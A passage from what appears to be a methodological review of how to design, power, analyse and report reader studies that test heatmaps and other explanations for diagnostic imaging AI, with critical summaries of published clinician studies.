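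A radiologist who accepts advice only when the heatmap looks sensible will reject some wrong predictions, but she will also reject correct predictions that come with an odd heatmap. A version of the software trained without lesion descriptions sometimes highlighted irrelevant structures even though its diagnosis was correct. Counting changed grades can't show how often readers make this error, because a radiologist who dismisses correct advice keeps her original grade. To measure it, researchers would have to show readers correct predictions, some with plausible heatmaps and others with misplaced ones, and compare how often readers whose first diagnosis was wrong switch in each group.

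They should also be careful about calling every such rejection a failure. If a radiologist overrules the invented pneumothorax tool because its heatmap is centred on the chest drain, and the tool happens to be right, her decision counts as under-reliance because the two reliance rates are based on outcomes. Over many films, including some without drains, her caution should lead to better decisions. This is another reason to include films on which the tool's shortcuts lead to wrong answers.

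### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians who express doubts about AI advice can still be misled by it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, while physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy whichever label it had.

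Trust questionnaires are still somewhat useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. That leaves more than 80% of the variation in following advice unexplained, and a questionnaire score doesn't indicate whether the advice was right. For a diagnostic tool, researchers need trust ratings and the two reliance rates from the same clinicians. If trust rises with an explanation while relative self-reliance falls, clinicians trust the tool more even though its wrong advice misleads them more often.

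Even a full record of decisions doesn't show whether clinicians used the explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran et al., 2024) recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked in a simulated hospital room. The doctors made prescribing decisions before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, with four types of explanation. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but did not pay noticeably more attention to the explanations, even though these might have helped most in the unsafe cases. How useful doctors said an explanation was did not correlate with how much attention they gave it.

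The study concerned treatment advice, where several doses may be acceptable and there is no image to recheck, so radiologists may behave differently. Looking at a display also doesn't prove that the doctor thought about it. But eye tracking could help explain a failure in a reader study. If radiologists follow wrong advice without looking at the heatmap, a better heatmap won't help, but if they study it first, the heatmap may be contributing to the error.

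## Readers, cases, sample size and analysis

A study with sound conditions and good questions can still fail if it has too few readers or the wrong ones. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 607 explainable AI papers that included user studies and found that most of the studies poorly represented the real users and settings the explanations were meant for.

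### Whom to recruit

The readers should be the people named in the claim. For the invented pneumothorax tool, they are radiologists who read chest X-rays.

Students and lay people are easier to recruit, but they can't stand in for radiologists because they face a different task. A lay person can't diagnose a pneumothorax, so she has to follow the tool or guess. She rarely has a correct first diagnosis to give up, which makes over-reliance almost impossible to measure. She also won't notice when a heatmap is over the wrong part of the chest. Medical students can do some of this, but a heatmap that helps them could still harm specialists, who make fewer mistakes for the tool to correct. Ratings can also differ between groups, as they did between lay people and medical students in the study of explanation formats. Students are still useful for finding confusing instructions and software faults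 before radiologists take part.

Doctors from different specialties aren't always interchangeable as study participants either. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of a tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Some mock-ups included a warning that the image was unlike the model's training data. All four non-radiologists wanted this warning, but only one radiologist did. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists depend more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. Eight people are too few to establish that the specialties differ, but a study that pooled them could hide a real difference. Researchers should either recruit one specialty or recruit enough of each to analyse them separately.

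Seniority and earlier use of AI also matter, and researchers can balance both across groups. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) balanced two groups of veterinary radiologists on years in the profession and experience of labelling images for AI training. Half of the 24 radiologists originally selected had done such labelling, and the rest had never used AI tools. They read X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI. One group saw the AI's output together with the image, and the other had to record a diagnosis before seeing it. Only 19 radiologists took part, 11 in one group and 8 in the other, but the median experience was still nine years in both.

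Researchers should record each reader's specialty, years of experience, number of relevant films read per week and any use of AI, including the tool under study. Readers who have labelled training images know something about how models learn, and may do better on a test of actual understanding whichever display they see. Readers who already use the tool have formed an opinion of it. Researchers should exclude anyone who helped to build the tool, and recruit from several hospitals because colleagues share habits and opinions. They should also report how many people they invited, since radiologists who volunteer for an AI study are probably more interested in AI than those who don't.

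### Which films to include

A random sample of films from a hospital archive would be realistic but inefficient, because most would be easy, few would show a pneumothorax, and the tool would be wrong on very few. Researchers therefore usually oversample hard films, films that show a pneumothorax, and films on which the tool is wrong, but each kind of oversampling has a drawback.

AI advice can make more difference on difficult X-rays. Fogliato and colleagues chose 40 X-rays, favouring those on which earlier experts had disagreed most. But disagreement among experts also makes the correct answer less certain. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it, and agreement between those radiologists was weak (a kappa of 0.44). Some of the AI's apparent errors may therefore have been findings that the majority missed. For the pneumothorax tool,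 a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray would be a better reference than a vote.

Films shown with right advice should also be about as difficult as films shown with wrong advice, which was not the case in the study by Solomon and colleagues. Researchers can have a few radiologists outside the main study read the films without AI, then match films on how often these radiologists were right.

Prevalence, the share of films that show the disease, can distort simple measures such as agreement. In the veterinary study, the AI flagged only 11% of all possible findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time. Agreement was also 89% in the group that diagnosed before seeing the AI's output, and 91% in the group that saw it immediately. The difference was larger among the findings the AI flagged, where agreement was 65% in the first group and 71% in the second.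 Researchers should report results separately for films with and without the disease. This is easier when half the films in the set are positive, though readers may then expect disease more often than they would at work.

The number of errors by the tool determines how well a study can measure over-reliance. Suppose the tool is right on 90% of ordinary films. A set of 40 would then contain four errors. If a radiologist's first diagnosis is right on three of those four, she contributes only three readings to the rate at which people hold firm against wrong advice. With 12 errors and the same skill, she would contribute nine. A suitable set for the invented tool might look like this:

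| Films (illustration) | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, with a drain | 12 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 2 | 6 |
| No pneumothorax, drain still in place | 2 | 6 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 12 | 0 |

The set has 20 positive and 20 negative films, and the tool makes as many false alarms as misses on them. It also includes the films that the tool misreads because it relies on drains. The films should be drawn at random within each category, because a researcher who picks them by hand may prefer those with attractive heatmaps.

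The drawback is that the tool now appears to be right on only 70% of films. Readers who notice will trust it less than they would at work, and may check its advice more carefully. In the pneumonia study by Radensky and colleagues, the tool was wrong by design on 11 of the 24 test films. The researchers showed correct predictions early where they could, because earlier work had found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it fail. This order protects readers' first impressions of the tool, but it puts the errors late in the session, when readers are more tired and have had more time to come to trust the tool, both of which could increase over-reliance.

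Another solution is to divide each condition into two blocks. Readers would first see 20 films on which the tool errs at its usual rate and complete the questionnaires on trust and perceived transparency. They would then read the 40 films in the table, which would be used to measure reliance. Researchers should tell every group the tool's accuracy in normal use and that the study films are not a typical sample. This may make readers more careful, but it should affect all conditions alike.

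Accuracy in an enriched set also needs converting before anyone applies it to a clinic:

expected accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, doctors were right on 89% of readings when the tool's advice was right and 25% when it was wrong. Each doctor received wrong advice on a quarter of readings, so the tool's error rate, e, was 0.25 and overall accuracy works out at 73%. If e were 0.05, accuracy would be 86%, assuming that doctors behaved the same way with a more reliable tool. They might well check its advice less, which would lower their accuracy when the advice was wrong.

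### How many readers

A sample-size calculation starts from the smallest difference worth detecting. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), a critical review of 220 papers with user studies, suggests that researchers in this field often give no reason for the number of people they recruit.

Suppose a manufacturer decides that a heatmap should raise perceived transparency by at least half a point on a seven-point scale. Assume that radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each condition, and that the correlation between each radiologist's two scores is 0.5. If the true difference is half a point, the study should have an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

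In a within-reader design, the analysis uses the difference between each reader's two scores. The variance of that difference is:

variance of the difference = 2 × SD² × (1 − correlation) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1

The required number of readers is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference ÷ (smallest difference)² = 7.84 × 1 ÷ 0.25 = 31.4

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. Since researchers have to estimate it from the same small sample, they need slightly more readers, about 34.

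A between-reader design avoids carry-over between conditions, but each radiologist has a score in only one condition, so the correlation can't reduce the number of readers needed. By the same formula, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 1 ÷ 0.25 = 62.7 readers, or about 64 after the correction. That makes 128 radiologists in total, almost four times as many as in the within-reader design.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. For the within-reader design:

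| Standard deviation | Correlation | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | about 46 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | about 34 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | about 21 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | about 55 |

A small pilot estimates these values imprecisely. If ten pilot readers have a standard deviation of 1.0, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8. Researchers should plan for a fairly pessimistic value and allow for dropouts. If one in five readers fails to finish, as happened in the EEG study described earlier, a team that needs 34 readers must enrol 43.

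If within-reader differences have a standard deviation of one point, a study with ten readers can reliably detect only a difference of about one point. Its power to detect a true difference of half a point is about 29%. The observed difference must be at least 0.72 points to reach significance, so if the true difference is 0.5, every significant estimate in that direction exaggerates it by more than 40%.

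Because specialists are scarce, some teams will have to accept less power. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had about 60% power to detect a one-percentage-point difference in agreement with the AI. They used a significance level of 10% instead of 5%, and said their experiment was too small to detect the slight differences in accuracy between groups. Such a team should present its study as an estimate of an effect, with a confidence interval, and should not treat a non-significant result as a finding.

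### Many ratings from few readers

Researchers sometimes try to make up for a shortage of readers by collecting more ratings from each. But ten radiologists who each rate 20 films do not provide 200 separate opinions to analyse, because a radiologist who finds the tool opaque on one film will probably find it opaque on the next.

The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between readers. If it is 0, knowing one of a reader's ratings says nothing about the others, and if it is 1, each reader gives the same rating every time. The number of independent ratings that would carry the same information about the group mean is:

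effective number = total ratings ÷ [1 + (ratings per reader − 1) × intraclass correlation]

For ten readers with 20 ratings each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 200 ÷ 10.5, or about 19. The 200 ratings give about as precise an estimate of the group mean as one rating from each of 19 radiologists.

| Readers | Ratings from each | Total ratings | Effective number |
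|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 38 |

Doubling the films per reader from 20 to 40 adds almost no information, whereas spreading the original 200 ratings over twice as many readers nearly doubles it. If the standard deviation is 1, an analysis of the original design that ignores the clustering of ratings within readers gives a standard error of 0.07 for the mean instead of the correct 0.23, so its confidence interval is less than a third as wide as it should be.

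The formula applies to the average rating in one condition. In a within-reader comparison, a reader's general tendency to give high or low ratings cancels out because it affects both conditions. The precision of the comparison is then limited by how much the heatmap's effect varies between readers. If the heatmap helps some radiologists a lot and others not at all, extra films again can't replace extra readers.

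Ratings of the same film also resemble each other. A film showing a faint pneumothorax under a confusing heatmap may get low ratings from everyone, and if it is one of only five films, it can determine the result no matter how many radiologists read it.

### A model for the ratings

If readers complete a scale once per condition, a paired t-test can compare their average scores with and without the heatmap. If they give ratings after every film, the analysis needs a model that accounts for clustering by reader and film. The model also needs to treat the answers as ordered categories, because the step from 6 to 7 on an agreement scale may not represent the same change in opinion as the step from 3 to 4.

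An ordinal mixed-effects model handles all three. For a rating from 1 to 7, it estimates the odds that the rating is above each level k, from 1 to 6:

log [P(rating > k) ÷ P(rating ≤ k)] = −θₖ + β × H + uᵢ + vᵢ × H + wⱼ

- θₖ is the threshold between rating k and the next one up. The model estimates six thresholds, so the categories need not be equally far apart.
- H is the condition: 0 for AI-only and 1 for the heatmap. β is the average effect of the heatmap, the number that the study is designed to estimate.
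- uᵢ is the general tendency of reader i to give high or low ratings.
- vᵢ is the difference between the heatmap's effect on reader i and its average effect.
- wⱼ is the tendency of case j to attract high or low ratings from everyone.

The reader and case terms are random effects because the model treats these readers and films as samples from larger populations. The threshold and condition terms are fixed effects. A crossover study also needs fixed effects for the session and the set of films.

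Suppose β is 0.69. Raising e to this power gives an odds ratio of 2, so the heatmap doubles the odds of a rating above any given level. If a typical radiologist has a 40% chance of giving a typical film a rating of 5 or more in the AI-only condition, her odds are 40 to 60. Doubling them gives 80 to 60, or a 57% chance. Most readers of a paper will find the two percentages easier to understand than the odds ratio, so researchers should report the percentages as well.

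Researchers often drop vᵢ to simplify the model, which is a mistake in a within-reader study. Without vᵢ, the model treats the heatmap's effect as the same for every radiologist, so two enthusiasts who rate 40 films each can produce a significant result for the whole group. With ten readers, the software may not estimate vᵢ well. In that case, comparing one average per reader is cruder but safer.

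The model also assumes that the heatmap shifts the odds by the same factor at every level of the scale. This assumption fails if, for example, heatmaps push moderate ratings toward both extremes. Researchers can check it by plotting the distribution of ratings in each condition. To test whether the heatmap's effect depends on whether the tool was right, they can add a term for the tool's correctness and another for its interaction with the heatmap.

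### Accuracy across readers and cases

Diagnostic accuracy has the same double clustering, and the standard way to handle it in radiology is multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis. In the usual design, every reader interprets every case in every condition and rates how likely disease is. The researchers calculate an accuracy measure for each reader in each condition, typically the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with the disease higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

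Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis compares the conditions while allowing for variation between readers, between cases and in how particular readers respond to particular cases. Two common versions are the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz and Obuchowski–Rockette methods. If the analysis treats both readers and cases as random samples, the result applies to other radiologists and other films of the same kind, but treating the cases as fixed limits the result to the films in the study.

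The area under the curve combines films with right and wrong advice, so it does not measure appropriate reliance. The rates at which readers switch to right advice and reject wrong advice need a separate analysis, using a logistic mixed-effects model. This model resembles the ordinal model but has only two outcomes, switched or did not switch.

### Several outcomes

A study that measures perceived transparency, perceived understanding, actual understanding, trust and both kinds of reliance tests at least six outcomes. If none of the effects were real and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A manufacturer could then advertise whichever result was favourable.

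The simplest protection against false positives from testing several outcomes is to name one primary outcome beforehand. If the claim is that a heatmap makes a tool seem more transparent, the primary outcome is the perceived transparency score. Researchers can adjust for testing the other, secondary outcomes with Holm's method. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose four secondary outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first passes because it is below 0.0125, but the second is above 0.0167, so the procedure stops and the last three are not significant. Without the adjustment, the first three would all have been significant at the 0.05 level.

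A claim such as "the heatmap increases perceived transparency without making radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice" requires two results. Because both must succeed, no adjustment for multiple testing is necessary. But if each part has 80% power and the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is 64%, so the study needs more readers.

### Claims of no effect

A non-significant difference can't support the second half of that claim, because it may only mean that the study was small. To show that two conditions are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to rule out a difference larger than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

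This example uses a margin of half a point on the trust scale and the same assumptions as before. With 34 readers and an observed difference of 0.1, the 90% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. It lies within the margin, so the researchers can say that the heatmap had no important effect on trust. With ten readers, the interval extends 0.58 points on either side of the estimate, so the study couldn't support that claim even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

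For over-reliance, only harm matters, so a single one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, is enough. The manufacturer might have to show that the heatmap lowers the rate at which readers resist wrong advice by no more than five percentage points. Clinicians should help choose this margin before the study, because a wide enough margin can make almost any harm look acceptable. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, readers' accuracy under wrong advice did not differ significantly between boxes and example films, but boxes would still have failed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin.

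### Perceived understanding and trust

Clinicians who say they understand a tool usually also say they trust it. This correlation doesn't show that the explanation raised understanding and that understanding then raised trust. Trust could make clinicians feel that they understand the tool, or a third factor could raise both ratings, such as enthusiasm for AI, a run of easy films or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements.

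Randomly assigning the heatmap lets researchers estimate its effect on each rating, but it doesn't randomize the feeling of understanding. A mediation analysis, which divides the rise in trust into a part that passes through understanding and a part that doesn't, can therefore be wrong even when its estimates look precise.

In this illustration, each radiologist's attitude to AI adds the same amount to both of her ratings, and each rating also has its own random variation of equal size. The two ratings therefore have a correlation of 0.5, although neither influences the other. The heatmap separately raises perceived understanding by 0.6 and trust by 0.3. In a mediation analysis, trust rises by 0.5 for every point of understanding within each group. The analysis therefore attributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, the entire rise in trust, to understanding, even though its true contribution is zero.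 The analysis by Truss and colleagues, which linked nearly all of a rise in trust to perceived understanding, is open to this objection.

Measuring attitudes to AI before the study and including them in the statistical model would reduce the error, but only for the factors measured. A stronger test would change understanding directly. Researchers could randomly assign half the radiologists to practise predicting the tool's outputs with feedback, check that their understanding improved, and then compare trust between the groups. This test would still be imperfect, because practice also shows radiologists how often the tool is wrong, which could itself affect their trust.

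### What to fix in advance and what to report

A preregistered protocol, which researchers deposit publicly with a date before they collect data, makes it harder to choose an outcome or an analysis after seeing the results. In the veterinary study, Fogliato and colleagues planned the overall comparison of the groups but added the analysis by medical urgency afterwards. They found in this added analysis that seeing the AI's output first had influenced the radiologists mainly on non-critical findings. They labelled the analysis as unplanned, so its result can be treated as an idea for the next study. They also left out the time for any image on which a radiologist spent more than 15 minutes, assuming a break, and reported that other limits would not have changed the results. Researchers should set such rules in the protocol.

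No existing guideline covers everything that a study of explanations should report. The closest for studies of clinicians is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Its 27 items, developed through a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries, cover how researchers recruited and trained users, how often users agreed with the AI, and how users' performance changed with experience. But Vasey and colleagues wrote it for small studies in which the AI affects the care of real patients, not for reader studies with archived films. They left out interpretability and trust because there was no generally accepted way to measure either. They also made a comparison group optional, which is reasonable for an early safety study but not for a study that claims to show the effect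 of an explanation. On comparisons, researchers should follow Pičulin and colleagues, who criticise most user studies for lacking a baseline, placebo explanations, a discussion of limitations or enough detail to repeat the work.

Guidelines for imaging AI add requirements for the films. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, assessed 16 such documents and found that none covered everything from development to monitoring in use. They recommended four without changes, including the 44-item update of CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024) published as *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. Its items include the qualifications and training of the people who labelled the images, and measures of how much they disagreed. For randomised trials, CONSORT-AI requires details of how people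 interact with the AI, the skills users need and an analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

Researchers should publish the completed checklist, with page numbers. The European Society of Radiology's summary *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* describes a review of papers that cited the CLAIM checklist. In 59% of cases, researchers claimed to have followed it without providing proof. When the reviewers checked claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

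This checklist combines items from these sources with what is needed to study explanations. Items marked "Additional" are essential for such a study but are not in DECIDE-AI.

| Topic | Before the study, specify | Afterwards, report | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and comparison | Users, task, display, AI-only condition and any placebo | Any departure from the plan | Pičulin and colleagues |
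| Readers | Entry criteria, target number and the reason for it | Numbers invited, enrolled and finished; specialty, seniority and AI use | Vasey and colleagues |
| Training | What readers will learn about the tool | Training given and number of films read with the tool | Vasey and colleagues |
| Tool and display | Software version and screenshots of each condition | Any changes during the study | Vasey and colleagues |
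| Faithfulness | The test and the result that counts as a pass | The result, including failures | Additional |
| Films | Sampling rule, prevalence, difficulty and error rate | Reference standard, qualifications of the labellers and their disagreement | Ochman and colleagues |
| Questionnaires and tests | Exact wording, scoring and timing | All items and scores, by condition | Additional |
| Analysis | Primary outcome, model, exclusions, margins and adjustment for multiple tests | Every planned result with its confidence interval; unplanned analyses labelled | Vasey and colleagues |
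| Reliance | How to count switches and diagnoses kept | Counts for each sequence of first diagnosis, advice and final diagnosis, with readers' reasons | Vasey and colleagues |
| Errors | What counts as a serious error | Films on which readers followed wrong advice, and likely causes | Vasey and colleagues |
| Learning | When to measure change over time | Performance and ratings from early and late films | Vasey and colleagues |
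| Openness | Where materials, data and code will be available | Limitations, funding, conflicts of interest and links to the materials | Pičulin and colleagues |

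## What studies with clinicians have found

Most studies of explanations for clinicians are too small to detect anything but large effects. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images, and included 51. The median study had 10 evaluators. For studies that measured an outcome explicitly, for example with a rating scale or an accuracy test, they recorded the direction of the result:

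| Outcome | Studies | Favourable | Mixed | No effect | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review has no category for perceived transparency, and the closest is understandability. Explanations do much worse on safety, meaning protection against accepting wrong predictions, than on any outcome that clinicians rate themselves. Both favourable safety results come from the same research group, Cabitza and colleagues, who designed their displays specifically to make readers deliberate.

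### Why 25 of 33 studies is not an effect size

In the trust row, a study of four radiologists counts as much as a survey of 97 clinicians, and a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three studies compare radiologists' trust with and without a heatmap. Two studies of 10 readers each find a rise of 0.8 points, and a study of 100 readers finds no change. Two of the three studies are favourable. But if readers' responses vary equally in all three, with a standard deviation of 1, the large study deserves ten times the weight of each small one:

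combined effect = (10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.8 + 100 × 0) ÷ 120 = 0.13 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.31, so there may be no effect. Ud Din and colleagues did not calculate a combined effect because the studies differed too much in their tasks, explanations and measures. That was sensible, but it means the counts don't measure how much explanations help.

Twenty of the studies could not have measured an effect because they were purely descriptive, with clinicians rating explanations without a comparison condition. Even in studies with a comparison, a gain counted in favour of explanations may come from the AI's prediction. For example, Ud Din and colleagues list the glioma study by Jin and colleagues among the favourable results for diagnostic decisions, although most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction.

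Small studies with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published, especially if the same team built and tested the explanation. This would further inflate the favourable counts.

The review also breaks its own rule that participants be healthcare professionals. The largest experiment it covers, by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), had 118 participants, none of them medical experts, who make up 14% of the review's 861 "clinicians". The experiment found that people understood and trusted counterfactual images more than two kinds of heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues call it the strongest evidence for explanations based on examples, but it doesn't show how clinicians would respond.

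The risk-of-bias ratings are also unreliable. They total 52 studies (31 at high risk, 13 at moderate and 8 at low) instead of 51. The study design counts also total 52, so one study probably appears twice. Any study with fewer than 10 clinicians is automatically rated high risk, so a large opinion survey can get a better rating than a small controlled experiment, even though only the experiment can show what an explanation changes.

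In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) looked for studies of practising clinicians that measured the effect of explanations on trust, using any type of medical data. Their search in March 2023 produced 10 studies. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect varied with the explanation. None had a low risk of bias.

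Favourable results are less common than in the newer review (5 of 10 against 24 of 33), but this doesn't mean that explanations have improved, because the two reviews have almost no studies in common. Only one of the seven imaging studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues included, on brain tumours, is also among the 51 in the newer review.

Their "increased trust" group also combines different kinds of evidence. In one study, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI if they found its results explainable, which is a correlation between two opinions. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had raised their trust. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The "no effect" group ranges from a study of two physicians to an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 223, in which explanations had little or no effect on trust. That was the largest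 experiment among the ten studies, and it supports explanations less than the overall count does.

Interviews from the same review suggest why an explanation may have no effect. Naiseh and colleagues studied physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs, a task that doesn't involve images. Some skipped the explanations because they were long, repetitive or irrelevant to the decision. Others misread them or looked only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of 41 practitioners, explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

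### Heatmaps and boxes

Radiologists who read prostate MRI have been among the harshest critics of heatmaps. Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) had ten radiologists evaluate nine methods that highlight influential areas of an image, including Grad-CAM and SHAP. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the radiologists reported low trust, poor understandability and no clinical utility. They mainly complained that the maps marked the wrong places. A companion study from 2022, also with ten radiologists, found that such maps did not improve lesion detection.

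The maps may have been unfaithful to the model. But if they accurately showed that the model relied on the wrong parts of the image, low trust was appropriate and the maps had served their purpose.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, by Jungmann and colleagues, reports a mammography study with four radiologists. They judged each breast lesion unaided, then saw a heatmap without the model's prediction, and then saw the prediction and its certainty. The radiologists came to like the heatmap, but it improved their accuracy only a little.

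| Information shown | Mean accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 75.0% | |
| Heatmap | 75.3% | 0.84 |
| Heatmap, prediction and certainty | 77.8% | 0.045 |

When radiologists changed a diagnosis because of the heatmap alone, 55% of the changes were wrong. This figure doesn't fit the table, which shows no fall in accuracy. With only two possible diagnoses, accuracy should fall if most changes are wrong. Both results still suggest that the heatmap alone was little help in diagnosis.

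All four radiologists said that their trust depended on the prediction and its certainty. They reported that a certainty of 70–80% with a plausible heatmap would make them reconsider. They first found the heatmap unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the edge of the lesion, while they looked for features such as asymmetry. By the end, all of them felt "more comfortable" with it and considered it a good guide to the quality of a prediction. Nobody tested whether they could use it to tell good predictions from bad ones. The heatmap also always came before the prediction, so the study can't show what a heatmap adds once a radiologist has seen the prediction.

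Boxes around suspicious areas helped somewhat more in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, the study of diabetic eye disease. The six ophthalmologists were right on 61.1% of images without AI, 75.8% when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 78.6% when they also saw the boxes. As in the glioma study, most of the gain came with the prediction.

According to the paper, boxes help most with difficult decisions. For mild disease, accuracy was 48.3% without AI, 61.7% with the prediction alone and 73.3% with the prediction and boxes. Only the difference between no AI and the prediction with boxes was statistically significant. The difference between the prediction alone and the prediction with boxes, which isolates the effect of the boxes, was about 14 of 120 readings (p = 0.13), so it is promising but uncertain. The statistical model also had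 no terms for individual readers or images, which probably makes all the results look more precise than they are.

The boxes were more clearly associated with speed. Ophthalmologists took 15.9 seconds per image with the prediction alone and 11.7 seconds with boxes. But they always used the boxes last, so some of the gain may come from practice. Their confidence in their own diagnoses did not change significantly.

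These boxes were unusually accurate, and in images that specialists had annotated, 96% of them contained a real sign of diabetic eye disease. An ophthalmologist could therefore use them to locate lesions without learning anything about the model. The study did not measure perceived transparency or trust, and three of its six readers also co-wrote the paper.

### Concepts, similar cases and opposing arguments

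Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) obtained much better results on prostate MRI than Gulum and colleagues. Seven radiologists used an interactive tool that explained its findings with concepts from clinical practice. Ud Din and colleagues report that the results were favourable for understanding, trust and the accuracy of PI-RADS scores, which rate how likely a lesion is to be significant cancer. They think the contrast between the two studies supports their view that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one.

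The contrast is a good reason to test that view but doesn't confirm it, because the two teams used different study designs and tools, and the readers in Hamm's study could interact with the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues also list Grad-CAM among the methods in Hamm's study, so the contrast doesn't cleanly separate concepts from heatmaps. A fair test would have the same radiologists use one model with both displays on comparable cases.

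Cabitza and colleagues tried to make clinicians think harder instead of showing them which parts of the input the model relied on. In a 2024 study, they gave 16 clinicians similar past cases to consider when making a decision. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most clearly. In a 2025 study with ten clinicians, they replaced the usual single answer with a "judicial" format that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. According to Ud Din and colleagues, this improved accuracy and made clinicians' trust better match the reliability of the advice.

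Opposing arguments could help because a clinician has to weigh them, whereas she can glance at a heatmap and move on. But the gain from similar cases was only about two percentage points, and both studies were small. The same group also ran a crossover study with 16 orthopaedists, in which adding coloured saliency maps to the AI's predictions did not improve accuracy.

Better decisions with the judicial format would not show that the tool had become more transparent. A manufacturer that used the format would have to measure perceived transparency separately, and might find that clinicians make better decisions even though the tool seems no more transparent to them.

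### Readers who would adopt a transparent tool

Clinicians often say that they would prefer to work with a tool that explains itself. In Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancer, which means recording the size and spread of the tumour. Each read three cases. For each case, the radiologist gave a stage, saw an AI recommendation, saw an explanation and could revise the stage after either step. The explanation was different each time:

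- A heatmap showed the areas that had supposedly influenced the recommendation.
- A feature plot showed how the AI supposedly grouped cases according to concepts it had learned.
- A decision tree set out the supposed steps from the image to the stage.

All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt a tool with heatmaps than one without explanations. Nine said the same of the feature plot and eight of the decision tree. But only one radiologist in the study changed a stage after seeing an explanation, although the researchers had altered one recommendation for each radiologist to provoke disagreement.

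Baskerville and colleagues also report that all three explanations were significantly useful, but their test was almost impossible to fail because it compared the ratings with 1, the lowest point on a five-point scale. Any rating of 2 or more therefore counted in favour of the explanation. The median ratings, between 3.5 and 4, are more informative and suggest moderate usefulness.

The recommendations and explanations were mock-ups based on a consultant's reports. All ten readers are co-authors of the paper and had an unusually strong interest in the subject, so their preference for explanations, even if sincere, is weak evidence about radiologists in general.

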